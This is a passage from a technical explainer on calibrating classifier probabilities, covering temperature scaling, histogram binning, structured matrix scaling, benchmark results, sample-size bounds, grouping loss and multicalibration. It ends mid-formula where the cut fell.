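In *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes*, ResNets on ImageNet had an average ECE of 15.3% before calibration. Histogram binning reduced it to 7.5% with the one-against-rest method, which fits a map for each class, and to 0.55% with top-versus-all, which fits a single map. Isotonic regression reduced it to 3.1% and 0.79%, respectively. With 10,450 classes, top-versus-all lowered a small network's ECE after histogram binning from 5.5% to 0.17%. Fitting histogram binning for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet took 129 seconds with one-against-rest and one second with top-versus-all.

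The same idea applies to temperature scaling, where it changes the loss instead of the map. The usual log loss depends on the probability of the true class, while the new loss depends on whether the prediction is right. For wrong predictions with confidence above 50%, the new loss has a steeper slope in T, which usually lowers average confidence. Temperature scaling's ECE on the ImageNet ResNets fell from 2.7% to 1.9%. On text tasks with three classes, the change made almost no difference.

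Top-versus-all histogram binning is not the best map for every purpose. ECE favors binned maps, and ten bins allow at most ten different confidences. On CIFAR-10, binning lowered the chance that a ResNet-50 gave a right prediction more confidence than a wrong one from 92% to 85%. The 2024 paper therefore recommends temperature scaling or isotonic regression when users need to rank predictions. Top-versus-all lowered the Brier score for most maps but not for isotonic regression, whose one-against-rest version had the lowest Brier score overall.

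Top-versus-all also does not give a full probability vector. If it lowers the predicted class's confidence from 50% to 35%, the other classes must share the remaining 65%. Scaling them up in proportion would raise a runner-up from 40% to 52%, giving it a higher probability than the predicted class.

### The 2017 comparison

Guo and colleagues compared most of these families in 2017, using the one-against-rest method for the binned maps. For the 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, they reported the following test results:

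| Map | ECE | Test error | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.53% | 27.83% | 1.50 |
| Temperature scaling | 1.26% | 27.83% | 1.04 |
| Vector scaling | 1.32% | 27.82% | 1.05 |
| Histogram binning | 2.66% | 34.78% | 1.44 |
| Isotonic regression | 4.99% | 28.41% | 1.21 |
| BBQ | 5.46% | 28.56% | 1.55 |
| Matrix scaling | 25.49% | 38.77% | 2.56 |

Histogram binning lowered accuracy by seven points, although its ECE alone would make it a reasonable third choice. The loss was larger on ImageNet, where binning raised the error of a DenseNet-161 from 23% to 48% while reducing ECE from 6.3% to 4.5%. Matrix scaling, which had 10,100 parameters and a calibration set of only 5,000 images, worsened both accuracy and ECE.

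Vector scaling learned almost the same multiplier for every class, which made it nearly identical to temperature scaling. Guo and colleagues concluded that miscalibration is "intrinsically low dimensional". They also expected any map with tens of thousands of parameters to overfit a small calibration set, even with regularisation.

Some of their own results suggested that flexible maps could do better. On CIFAR-10, matrix scaling has only 110 parameters, which were again fitted on 5,000 images. For the 110-layer ResNet, it had the lowest log loss of all the maps, 0.205, compared with 0.210 for temperature scaling. Its ECE, which measures calibration only for the top class, was slightly worse, at 1.0% against 0.8%.

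### How structured matrix scaling avoids overfitting

Matrix scaling also has theoretical support. Berta and colleagues extended their two-class model to several classes, with normally distributed inputs in each class and a linear classifier. If all classes have the same covariance, matrix scaling can correct the classifier exactly. If the covariances differ, the ideal map is quadratic in the logits and needs K³ + K² + K parameters, or about a million for 100 classes. They considered that too many and focused on making matrix scaling usable.

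Structured matrix scaling first applies temperature scaling and then fits a matrix with three groups of parameters:

$$W = I + \mathrm{diag}(v) + M, \qquad \text{new logits} = W\mathbf{z} + b.$$

The identity matrix I leaves the temperature-scaled logits as they are. The vector v adjusts each class's own multiplier, the off-diagonal matrix M lets classes influence one another, and b adds a constant to each class. With n calibration examples, the fit minimises

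$$\text{average log loss} + \frac{K}{n}\lVert b\rVert^2 + \frac{K}{n}\lVert v\rVert^2 + \frac{K(K-1)}{n}\lVert M\rVert^2,$$

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. If all three groups are zero, the map is temperature scaling. If only M is zero, it is vector scaling. The penalty on M is K − 1 times as strong as the other two, so the map uses interactions between classes only when the data strongly support them. All the penalties weaken as n grows.

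A rough calculation shows how the penalty adapts. Suppose that, near its best unpenalised value m*, the log loss rises with one entry m of M as ½h(m − m*)². Adding a penalty λm² moves the minimum to

$$m = \frac{h}{h + 2\lambda}\,m^*.$$

Take h = 0.05 as an invented value for the curvature:

| Classes | Calibration examples | λ | Share of m* that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5,000 | 0.018 | 58% |
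| 100 | 5,000 | 1.98 | 1% |
| 100 | 500,000 | 0.0198 | 56% |

With 100 classes and 5,000 examples, M almost disappears. With a hundred times as much data, more than half of each entry survives.

Temperature scaling has to come first because it brings different networks' logits to a similar scale. Without it, if one network's logits were ten times as large as another's, the same change in M would shift its output ten times as far. A fixed penalty would then be too weak for very confident networks and too strong for others.

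Dirichlet calibration also penalises its matrix, but its penalty becomes weaker per entry as the number of entries grows. With its default strength of 0.001 and 100 classes, each squared off-diagonal entry has a weight of about 0.0000001. In structured matrix scaling with 5,000 examples, the weight is 1.98. The difference is visible on CIFAR-100, where the maps changed the test log loss as follows:

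| Network | Temperature scaling | Structured matrix scaling | Dirichlet calibration | Matrix scaling, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, 110 layers | −0.602 | −0.608 | +0.400 | +35.4 |
| DenseNet, 40 layers | −0.961 | −0.970 | +1.08 | +29.0 |
| LeNet, 5 layers | −0.134 | −0.273 | +0.166 | +8.2 |

The penalty mostly prevented harm on the two deep networks, where the improvement over temperature scaling was tiny. On the small LeNet, the matrix doubled the improvement.

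Users don't need to tune the penalties. Berta and colleagues searched for better settings on 33 tabular datasets, but on 32 others the tuned settings did no better than the formula above. Over 1,365 tabular experiments, structured matrix scaling lowered log loss by an average of 0.021, compared with 0.015 for temperature scaling. Matrix scaling without a penalty raised log loss by 0.064. Structured matrix scaling was also about 70 times as fast to fit as Dirichlet calibration.

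### What CalArena measured

In May 2026, Berta and colleagues published *CalArena*, which tests about twenty calibration maps in nearly 2,000 experiments. Each experiment covers one model on one dataset and uses separate predictions to fit and test the maps.

| Benchmark | Models | Datasets | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabRepo, two classes | 8 | 104 | 832 |
| TabArena, two classes | 11 | 30 | 314 |
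| Vision, two classes | 9 | 3 | 13 |
| TabRepo, multiclass | 8 | 65 | 520 |
| TabArena, multiclass | 11 | 8 | 84 |
| Vision, multiclass | 10 | 6 | 20 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 8 | 1 | 8 |

TabRepo contains predictions from classical tabular models, such as logistic regression and boosted trees, along with two neural networks. TabArena covers newer tabular models, including several pretrained ones. The vision benchmarks cover models ranging from 1990s-style convolutional networks to recent transformers.

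The main measure is the win rate. If Φ_i is the post-hoc improvement of map i in Brier score and there are m competitors, then

$$\text{win rate}(i) = \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\mathbf{1}(\Phi_i > \Phi_j).$$

A map's win rate in one experiment is the fraction of the others it beats, so a map that beats 15 of 19 scores 0.79. Its final score is the average over all experiments in a benchmark. The uncorrected model is included in the comparison, with an improvement of zero. The win rate measures how often a map beats the others but not by how much, so the average improvements matter too.

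### Results with two classes

Quadratic scaling, Platt scaling on the log-odds and beta calibration had the best average win rates across the three two-class benchmarks, in that order. All three are logistic maps. Spline calibration came fourth. The average improvements in Brier score, multiplied by 100, were as follows:

| Map | TabRepo | TabArena | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic scaling | 0.36 | 0.25 | 3.21 |
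| Platt scaling, log-odds | 0.30 | 0.25 | 3.39 |
| Beta calibration | 0.34 | 0.25 | 3.17 |
| Spline calibration | 0.35 | 0.22 | 2.85 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.24 | 0.14 | 2.81 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.23 | 0.15 | 3.02 |
| Platt scaling, probabilities | 0.16 | 0.05 | 1.08 |
| Histogram binning, equal counts | −0.44 | −0.30 | 2.60 |

On classical tabular models, the best maps had a win rate of only about 0.6, not far above that of the uncorrected predictions. The best average improvement was 0.36, with a margin of error of 0.39, so the typical benefit may be close to zero. On vision models, Platt scaling had a win rate above 0.8.

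On the two-class TabRepo benchmark, histogram binning with equally filled bins reduced the ECE the most, by 2.4 percentage points. However, it had the worst Brier score of any map and lowered accuracy by 0.6 points.

Berta and colleagues conclude that smooth maps work better than maps with steps, citing centred isotonic regression's higher win rates than ordinary isotonic regression. The centred version also had the larger average improvement on tabular data (0.30 against 0.23 on TabRepo), but the ordinary version had the larger one on two-class vision data (3.02 against 2.60).

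### Results with more classes

Structured matrix scaling had the best average win rate on the three smaller multiclass benchmarks. It reached nearly 0.7 on TabRepo and nearly 0.95 on vision. Structured vector scaling, which drops the off-diagonal matrix, came second, and ordinary vector scaling came third. The table gives Brier improvements multiplied by 100. Its last column gives the change in accuracy on vision, in percentage points. A dash marks maps that were too slow for 1,000 classes.

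| Map | TabRepo | TabArena | Vision | ImageNet | Accuracy, vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured matrix scaling | 0.63 | 0.02 | 5.17 | – | +0.83 |
| Structured vector scaling | 0.52 | 0.02 | 4.80 | 0.33 | +0.54 |
| Vector scaling | 0.50 | 0.00 | 4.83 | 0.00 | +0.62 |
| Splines, one against rest | 0.52 | 0.03 | 4.39 | – | +0.35 |
| Ensemble temperature scaling | 0.42 | 0.00 | 4.06 | 0.42 | 0.00 |
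| Temperature scaling | 0.41 | −0.02 | 4.09 | 0.32 | 0.00 |
| Isotonic regression, one against rest | 0.45 | −0.06 | 4.16 | −1.46 | +0.16 |
| Dirichlet calibration | 0.36 | −0.01 | 0.06 | – | −1.33 |
| Matrix scaling, no penalty | −0.04 | −0.06 | −10.12 | – | −4.39 |
| Histogram binning, equal counts | −4.39 | −1.81 | −5.10 | −65.06 | −10.92 |

On vision, structured matrix scaling's advantage is smaller than its win rate of 0.95 suggests. Temperature scaling, which has a single parameter, achieved 79% of structured matrix scaling's improvement in Brier score. The remaining 21% still matters to anyone who uses the full probability vector, and structured matrix scaling also raised accuracy by 0.83 points. A map that changes predictions can therefore improve them, but users who need the original predictions have to avoid such maps.

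The choice of measure partly explains why the 2017 study saw so little benefit in flexible maps. On vision, structured matrix scaling reduced the ECE by 8.9 percentage points and temperature scaling by 8.6, so judged by ECE alone, temperature scaling's single parameter still seems almost enough. The penalty in structured matrix scaling is the other part of the explanation. Ordinary matrix scaling finished last on vision, while the structured version, with the same number of parameters, finished first.

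The best map also depends on the number of classes. On TabRepo datasets with three classes, one-against-rest splines beat structured matrix scaling more often than not. Structured matrix scaling moved ahead as datasets with four, five and six classes were added to the comparison. On ImageNet, where a matrix would need about a million parameters, ensemble temperature scaling won nearly every comparison. Of the one-against-rest maps fast enough to run there, only Platt scaling improved the Brier score.

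General-purpose learning algorithms made poor calibration maps in most benchmarks, even with shallow decision trees and early stopping. CatBoost, which builds many small decision trees in sequence, had the largest average Brier improvement on multiclass TabRepo (0.65) but won less often than structured matrix scaling. In a separate two-class test, CatBoost improved when Berta and colleagues limited the depth of its trees and required the corrected probabilities to rise with the original ones.

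### Limits of the benchmark

The developers of structured matrix scaling also built *CalArena*, and they had already used the same TabRepo datasets to check the method's default penalties. Those defaults are all set to one, which left little room to fit them to the benchmark. The vision results use different data but come from far fewer experiments. Structured matrix scaling's improvement there is 5.17, with a margin of error of 1.82.

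The benchmark ran all maps with fixed settings. This may be unfair to Dirichlet calibration, whose developers recommend choosing its penalties by cross-validation on each dataset. The benchmark also leaves out some competing methods, including the order-preserving networks of Rahimi and colleagues, which were too slow. It includes no top-versus-all maps, so it does not show whether they would beat structured matrix scaling for users who need only a confidence score. It also does not cover language models.

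Implementation can matter as much as the choice of map. In the 2025 tabular experiments, the original 2017 temperature-scaling code raised log loss by an average of 0.028 because its optimiser did not converge properly, while a newer implementation lowered it by 0.015. The developers have since fixed the original code.

*CalArena* fits every map to probabilities, even when logits are available. This makes no difference for temperature scaling, but when vector scaling was fitted to raw logits on ImageNet, it did much worse and never improved on the uncorrected model. Adding a constant c to every logit doesn't change the softmax output. But vector scaling multiplies the logit for each class k by its own factor a_k, so the constant becomes a_k c, which differs between classes and changes the calibrated probabilities. Fitting vector scaling to the logarithms of the probabilities avoids this,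 because they don't depend on c.

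## How much labelled data does a calibration map need?

An accuracy-preserving map cannot change any prediction, but the probabilities it outputs depend on parameters estimated from a sample. Suppose the 100 toy predictions made at 95% confidence are the calibration set. Another 100 predictions from the same network would probably not contain exactly 80 right ones. The standard error of the estimated rate is

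$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times0.2}{100}} = 0.04,$$

or 4 percentage points. In about two thirds of such samples, between 76% and 84% of the predictions are right, and the fitted temperature lies between 1.78 and 2.55. The ideal value is 2.12.

Halving the standard error takes four times as many examples. At a true rate of 80%, a standard error of 1 point requires 1,600. Histogram binning estimates a separate rate for every bin. If the true rate is 80% in each of ten bins, ten examples per bin give a standard error of 13 points, and reaching 1 point in every bin takes 16,000 examples in total. Bins of near-certain predictions need fewer, since 100 examples give a standard error of 1 point at a true rate of 99%.

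For maps fitted by minimising log loss, a standard approximation gives the price of estimation. If the map has d parameters and the calibration set has n examples, the average log loss on new data exceeds the lowest value the family can reach by about

$$\frac{d}{2n}.$$

The approximation assumes that n is much larger than d and that the family contains the ideal map. In the toy case, estimating one parameter from 100 examples adds 0.005 to the expected loss, while the correction lowers the loss by 0.140. With 100 classes and 5,000 examples, estimation error adds 0.0001 for temperature scaling and 0.02 for vector scaling, which has 200 parameters. Unpenalised matrix scaling has 10,100 parameters and would need about 50,000 examples to bring the added loss down to 0.1.

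### Experiments with smaller calibration sets

*Auditing Routing Entropy as an Uncertainty Signal in Attention-Residual Transformers* (2026) refitted three maps on random subsets drawn from 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, five times for each subset size. With all 5,000 images, each map had an ECE between 0.010 and 0.011. As the subsets shrank, the ECE of the two maps that work in two dimensions rose to about 0.035. Temperature scaling, the one-dimensional map, needed the fewest examples.

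*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) applied matrix scaling, with 20 parameters, to a language model's answers to four-option exam questions. With 50 calibration questions, the fitted matrix was far from the identity, a sign of overfitting. The ECE fell quickly until the calibration set reached 150 to 200 questions, or roughly ten per parameter, then levelled off or fluctuated. For one model, it rose from 0.042 with 200 questions to 0.066 with 500, probably because the test set was smaller. All the questions came from a pool of 1,000, so a larger calibration set left fewer questions for testing, which makes the ECE noisier and pushes it upward.

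In image segmentation, Kirscher and colleagues varied the calibration set from 5 to 99 street scenes and from 3 to 50 brain scans. Results were generally stable at around 50 images. Each image contributes many labelled pixels, although neighbouring pixels provide overlapping information.

More data also changes which map is best. In *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration*, Berta and colleagues grouped 104 two-class tabular datasets by the size of their calibration sets. Temperature, Platt and quadratic scaling performed about equally well on the smallest sets, and quadratic scaling did better than the other two on larger ones. With more than two classes, structured matrix scaling had the best average rank at every size, because its penalty weakens as the calibration set grows.

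A large calibration set does not help if it differs from the data the model will be used on. *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026) used recent data to recalibrate models that predict clicks on online content. Across three runs, 14 to 17 of 48 recalibrations raised the ECE. In the worst case, Platt scaling raised it from 0.0054 to 0.0112. According to the paper's analysis, these increases came from differences between the recent data and the target data, not from sample size.

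### Sample bounds for scaling and binning

In *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, Kumar and colleagues compare how many examples different maps need to reach a calibration error of ε, measured as the root of the mean squared gap. The table, where B is the number of bins, leaves out constants and logarithms, so only the ratios between its entries are meaningful.

| Map | Examples needed | ε = 0.02, B = 10 | ε = 0.02, B = 100 |
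|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling, such as Platt scaling | 1/ε² | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Histogram binning | B/ε² | 25,000 | 250,000 |
| Scaling, then binning | 1/ε² + B | 2,510 | 2,600 |

The bound for scaling holds only if some curve in the chosen family has an error that low. Scaling followed by binning is their own proposal, and it divides the calibration set into three parts:

1. Fit a smooth curve, such as a sigmoid, on one part.
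2. Use another part to set bin boundaries so that each bin holds equally many of the curve's outputs.
3. On the remaining part, average the curve's outputs within each bin, and use that average for every new prediction in the bin.

Histogram binning would average the labels in step 3, and labels vary much more than the curve's outputs. If the outputs in a bin are spread evenly between 75% and 85%, their standard deviation is 2.9 percentage points. The average of 100 outputs then has a standard error of 0.3 points, compared with 4 points for the average of 100 labels.

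The drawback of this saving is that if the curve is wrong, the averages are wrong too. The theorem therefore guarantees only that the result's squared calibration error is at most twice that of the best curve in the family, plus ε². It also requires the family to be smooth and one-to-one, with finitely many parameters.

On CIFAR-10, with 1,000 calibration examples and 100 bins per class, scaling followed by binning had a 35% lower calibration error than histogram binning. In simulations, the squared error of both methods halved when the number of examples doubled.

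### Which maps can have a guarantee without assumptions?

A stronger kind of guarantee makes no assumption about the shape of the miscalibration. Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, require that a corrected probability h(X) satisfy

$$\mathbb{P}\bigl(\,|\,\mathbb{E}[Y\mid h(X)] - h(X)\,| \le \varepsilon\,\bigr) \ge 1-\alpha$$

for every two-class model and every distribution of the data. The only condition is that the calibration examples and the new input are independent draws from the same source. They proved that no one-to-one map can meet this requirement with an ε that shrinks to zero, however large the calibration set. This rules out temperature scaling, Platt scaling and beta calibration.

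The argument relies on the map being one-to-one, which is also why temperature scaling preserves refinement error. The true frequency behind a prediction is therefore the same before and after correction, so a guarantee of ±ε would give a confidence interval of width 2ε for that frequency. But when scores vary continuously, no score occurs twice in the sample. It is then impossible to tell from the data whether every score has a frequency of 50% or neighbouring scores jump erratically between 0% and 100%. An interval that is valid in both cases must have an average width of at least 0.5 − α, so at α = 0.1, ε cannot fall below 0.2.

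The theorem is consistent with temperature scaling working well. In practice, frequencies are unlikely to jump between neighbouring scores. If we assume they change smoothly, we can hope for much better than 20 points, but a finite sample cannot verify that assumption.

Histogram binning escapes the theorem because it merges many scores into one, which gives repeated observations of the same output. Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting*, proved that with B equally filled bins, all bins are simultaneously within

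$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2B/\alpha)}{2(\lfloor n/B\rfloor - 1)}}$$

of their true frequencies, with probability at least 1 − α. Here ⌊n/B⌋ is n/B rounded down. They suggest the following numbers of bins for α = 0.1:

| Calibration examples | Bins | Examples per bin | Guaranteed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 200 | 10.8 points |
| 5,000 | 10 | 500 | 7.3 points |
| 20,000 | 22 | 909 | 5.8 points |

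With ten bins, it takes 2,900 labelled examples to guarantee that the calibration error is within 10 percentage points in every bin at once. A weaker guarantee, which covers a random new prediction instead of every bin, takes about 1,500. An earlier proof required 17,500 for the weaker guarantee because it used separate data to set the bin boundaries and to estimate the rate in each bin.

The same dataset can be used to set the bin boundaries and to estimate the probability in each bin. Suppose the median score of the calibration set divides two bins. Given that median, the examples below it behave like independent draws from the part of the population below it, and the same holds above it. The proof only has to leave out the median example. On credit default data, ten bins reached the weaker guarantee's accuracy with 500 examples, or with 1,000 when half were used to set the boundaries.

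### Why the guaranteed maps often predict worse

Smooth maps outperform binned ones in *CalArena*, the benchmark by Berta and colleagues. This is consistent with the theorems, which bound calibration error but not refinement error. For example, a single bin that always outputs the overall class frequency is guaranteed to be calibrated to within 10 percentage points after 150 examples, but it discards everything the network learned.

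A rough calculation shows how much error binning adds. If 1,000 examples are split evenly into ten bins, each estimated rate near 80% has a variance of 0.0016. Using one estimate for a bin whose true frequencies are spread evenly over a width of 0.1 adds a squared error of 0.0008. Together, these errors raise the Brier score, summed over both classes, by about 0.005. This is comparable to the best map's average gain of 0.0036 on two-class tabular data in *CalArena*, so these errors can cancel the benefit of the correction.

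For most uses, a smooth map's better average performance matters more than protection against erratic frequencies. Binning makes sense when someone needs an error bound that does not depend on an assumed curve, but a smooth map can still be applied first. Gupta and Ramdas found that applying Platt scaling before binning helped in their experiments.

*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) warns that a guarantee for a set or interval may no longer hold once that set or interval is reduced to a single number. For example, the Venn–Abers guarantee applies to the pair of probabilities the method computes, not to the single value obtained by merging them.

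### Dependent pixels, unreliable labels and many groups

The bounds for binning assume independent examples, but neighbouring pixels are not independent. In *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation*, Viti and Holler (2026) derived a bound that accounts for how strongly each pixel's label influences the others. Let R be the total influence of one pixel, including a value of 1 for itself. If R is the same everywhere and the error of interest is small, N pixels count as roughly N/R² independent ones, so one million pixels with R = 20 would count as 2,500. In their tests, the bound was tight with as few as 50 images, and their binned map outperformed existing post-hoc methods.

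*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) proves a guarantee for binning when each example has several unreliable labels instead of one reliable label. The guarantee requires bins chosen on separate data, and it then covers every assignment of probabilities to those bins, including the one fitted to the sample.

Calibrating within each of many groups, such as patients of different ages, takes more data than calibrating overall. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that reaching an ECE of ε in every group takes on the order of 1/ε³ examples in the worst case, if the number of groups can grow as a power of 1/ε. Ordinary calibration takes on the order of 1/ε². For ε = 0.05, that is 8,000 examples for the groups and 400 for ordinary calibration, ignoring constants and logarithms. If the number of groups is fixed, the rate stays at 1/ε².

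### What the g-layers theorem proves

In *Post-hoc Calibration of Neural Networks by g-Layers*, Rahimi, Mensink and colleagues (2020) add a small network, g, between the frozen network's logits and the softmax. They prove that the output is fully calibrated if g minimises the expected log loss over all functions of the logits, even if the original network is not optimal or fully trained. This agrees with the earlier result that the ideal map replaces each prediction with the true class frequencies among the inputs that receive it.

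The theorem assumes that the search covers all functions and finds the best one, and that the loss is averaged over the true data distribution. In practice, g has a limited form and is fitted on a finite calibration set, and the theorem does not give a sample size at which its result approximately holds.

In the experiments, the added network g had one to five layers and, on ImageNet, as many as 24 million weights. Rahimi and colleagues initialised it to leave the logits unchanged, penalised large weights and chose the training settings by five-fold cross-validation within the calibration set. For a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, three added layers reduced the ECE from 18.5% to 1.6%, compared with 2.4% for temperature scaling. For a DenseNet on CIFAR-10, four added layers gave an ECE of 1.7%, worse than the 0.9% from temperature scaling. Large added networks gave very good calibration on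 the calibration set but not always on test data, and how best to prevent this remained an open question.

### Why the training set misleads, and what reuse costs

A network that has memorised its training data makes almost no mistakes on that data. Suppose the toy network's confidence is still 95%, but it is right on 99.9% of its training examples. Fitting a temperature to those examples gives T = 0.43, which raises the confidence to 99.9%. On new data, where 80% of the predictions are right, this temperature increases the log loss from 0.64 to 1.38.

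As Mattei and Loureiro note, Platt fit the sigmoid on training data. He softened the labels to compensate, so with 1,000 positive examples, the target for each is 1,001/1,002 instead of 1. This keeps the fitted confidence below 100% even if the classifier makes no errors on the training set, but it cannot measure how often the classifier errs on new data.

Practitioners often fit the map on the same validation set they used to select the model, where the selected model tends to look more accurate than it is. If 200 models each have a true accuracy of 80% and make independent errors, the one that scores best on 1,000 validation examples will appear about 3.5 points more accurate than it is. A map fitted on those examples would leave the model overconfident by a similar amount. With 10,000 examples, the overstatement is about 1.1 points. The effect is smaller when the candidates are versions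 of one model, because they usually make similar errors.

In their tabular experiments, Berta and colleagues fitted the calibration maps on the same validation data they had used to choose among as many as 200 settings per model. They acknowledged the risk, but calibration still lowered the test loss substantially. Reusing validation data can therefore be worthwhile, although the experiments don't show how much better a fresh calibration set would have been.

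### Cross-fitting

When labelled data are scarce, cross-fitting lets every example serve both training and calibration:

1. Divide the data into k equal parts.
2. For each part, train a network on the other parts and record its predictions on the part left out.
3. Pool all these predictions and fit one calibration map to them.
4. Apply the map to the final model, for example a network trained on all the data.

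With 1,000 labelled examples, setting aside 200 to fit the map leaves 800 to train the network. Cross-fitting uses all 1,000 to fit the map, and each prediction in the pool comes from a network that did not train on that example. Berta and colleagues used eight parts in their tabular experiments.

K-fold cross-validation requires k training runs, which take little compute for a decision tree but often too much for a large network. It also fits the map to predictions from networks trained on slightly less data than the final one, so their confidence may differ slightly from the final network's. For large networks, a separate calibration set is usually more practical, especially with temperature scaling, which needs few examples.

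### When feedback is limited

Some teams collect labels gradually and want to stop once the estimates are precise enough. The usual bounds are not valid in this case, because the sample size depends on the results. Gupta and colleagues give slightly wider intervals for binned maps that hold at all sample sizes simultaneously, so the team can check after every label.

In other cases, the labels are available but the model's probabilities are hidden. Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries*, assume that one can ask a two-class model a single yes-or-no question per example: is the probability of class 1 at least t? If the true class is 1 and the hidden probability s is below t, the example incurs a loss of 1 − t. Weighting these losses by 1/(t(1 − t)) and adding them up over all thresholds gives the log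 loss:

$$\int_s^1 \frac{1-t}{t(1-t)}\,dt = -\ln s.$$

One random threshold per example, with the right weight, therefore estimates the log loss correctly on average. The same method can estimate the loss after temperature scaling, but on any finite sample this estimate falls to zero as the temperature goes to infinity, so minimising it directly would push every prediction to 50%.

Hidden probabilities also make the estimates noisier. For the squared error of the class 1 probability, the extra variance is at most 1/(3n), but for log loss it can be large when the model makes confident mistakes. The effect is greater for estimates of the calibration error. According to the bounds that Plaud and colleagues compare, reducing the mean squared error of that estimate tenfold takes about 32 times as many examples when the probabilities are visible and about 316 times as many when they are hidden.

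## When does a single calibration map fail?

Even with plenty of labelled data, a calibration map can fail for two reasons. The network may be right more often on some inputs than on others with the same output, but the map assigns them all the same confidence. The data may also change after the fit, so that predictions with a given output are right more or less often than they were on the calibration set.

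### Two groups with the same confidence

Suppose a two-class network labels X-rays from two hospitals, A and B, with equal numbers of images from each. It assigns 80% confidence to every prediction but is right on 90% of A's images and 70% of B's. Overall accuracy is 80%, so the ECE is zero, but the network is underconfident by 10 points at A and overconfident by 10 points at B. If a physician reviews only predictions with confidence below 75%, none of B's images are reviewed, even though the network is right on only 70% of them.

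More data from the same two hospitals would not help, because the best single temperature is already 1. One temperature per hospital does help. An 80% prediction has a logit gap of ln 4, so the two temperatures are

$$T_A = \frac{\ln 4}{\ln 9} \approx 0.63, \qquad T_B = \frac{\ln 4}{\ln (7/3)} \approx 1.64.$$

Separate calibration maps for the two hospitals correct the confidence to 90% and 70%. They lower the average log loss from 0.500 to 0.468 without changing any prediction, but applying them requires the name of the hospital as well as the network's output.

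In practice, groups of questions can need corrections in opposite directions. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) fits a separate temperature for each group of questions that a model called Laya answers, on top of the temperatures the model already applies. One group needed a further factor of about 4.2 and another needed a factor below 1, so any shared factor other than 1 would have made one of them worse.

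### Grouping loss

The drop of 0.032 in the hospitals' log loss is their grouping loss, the same quantity as in the earlier example of clear and blurred images. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, developed a way to estimate it for real networks. Let Q be the vector of true class probabilities for one input, and let C be the average of Q over all inputs with the same output. For the Brier score,

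$$\text{grouping loss} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert Q - C\rVert^2.$$

At hospital A, each image contributes (0.9 − 0.8)² + (0.1 − 0.2)² = 0.02. Each image at B contributes the same amount, so the grouping loss is 0.02.

For real images Q is unknown, since most have only one label. The method therefore estimates a lower bound:

1. Sort the test predictions into bins by confidence.
2. In each bin, use half of the images to fit a decision tree that divides them into regions of differing accuracy. The tree works on the network's internal features, taken from the layer just before the logits.
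3. On the other half, compute the accuracy of each region and average the squared distances from the bin's overall accuracy.
4. Subtract the amount that sampling noise would produce, and the amount due to differences in confidence within the bin.

If a tree separated the two hospitals perfectly, the estimate would be the full 0.02. If each region instead held three quarters of one hospital's images and a quarter of the other's, the regions' accuracies would be 85% and 75%, and the estimate would be only 0.005.

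Perez-Lebel and colleagues applied this method to 15 image networks trained on ImageNet. They found little or no grouping loss on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but most of the networks had substantial grouping loss on ImageNet-R, which contains 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of ImageNet classes. Isotonic regression calibrated a ConvNeXt on these images overall, but the network remained strongly overconfident in one part of its feature space and underconfident in another. A language model that sorted questions by topic also showed grouping loss on five topics it had not been fine-tuned on, but no sign of it on the five it had.

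The contrast suggests that grouping loss matters most on unfamiliar data, although a lower bound near zero does not prove that it is absent. Grouping loss also depends on the network. On ImageNet-R, a Vision Transformer had less of it than ConvNeXt and slightly higher accuracy. Grouping loss can therefore be reduced by choosing a different network or by using a map that takes in more information about the input, but not by refitting the same map on more data.

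### Temperatures that depend on the input

Joy and colleagues set a separate temperature for each input, to raise confidence where the network is likely to be right and lower it where it is likely to be wrong. An autoencoder learns to compress the frozen classifier's internal features so that each class forms a cluster. For each input, the method scores how well the compressed features fit each cluster, and a small network turns these K scores, one per class, into a temperature. Misclassified inputs tended to lie far from the cluster centres. Joy and colleagues reported a lower ECE than with a single temperature on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, including on shifted data. Training took less than a minute on most datasets.

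*Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling* (2025) computes the temperature from the margin g, the gap between the two largest logits. The margin is informative because it limits which temperatures can produce a given confidence. For K classes and a target confidence c above 50%,

$$\frac{g}{\ln\frac{(K-1)\,c}{1-c}} \;\le\; T \;\le\; \frac{g}{\ln\frac{c}{1-c}}.$$

T is at its lower limit when all the other classes tie for second place, and it approaches its upper limit when only one of them has a non-negligible probability. With ten classes, a margin of 2 and a target of 80%, T must lie between 0.56 and 1.44.

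A temperature based on the margin can correct different confidence levels by different amounts, which reduces calibration error. But both hospitals would get the same temperature, because their logits are the same. To lower grouping loss, the temperature has to depend on information that is not in the logits, such as the internal features or the name of the hospital.

A single temperature is hard to beat consistently. Qian, Liang and Adams (2025) acknowledge in *Extending Temperature Scaling with Homogenizing Maps* that input-dependent temperatures can improve calibration substantially but require many more parameters. They suggest that a single temperature performs so well because it very rarely overfits. An input-dependent temperature is therefore most promising when calibration data are plentiful and some known feature separates reliable predictions from unreliable ones.

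### Multicalibration

Each patient belongs to several groups at once, based on age, sex and the scanner that took their image. Multicalibration requires a model to be approximately calibrated within every group in a chosen collection, even if the groups overlap. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced the idea and proved that such a predictor exists for any collection of large groups. The predictor need only be slightly more complex than the descriptions of the groups.

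For a predicted probability f(X) of an event Y, one version of the definition requires

$$\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}\,[\,h(X)\,g(f(X))\,(Y - f(X))\,]\,\bigr| \le \alpha$$

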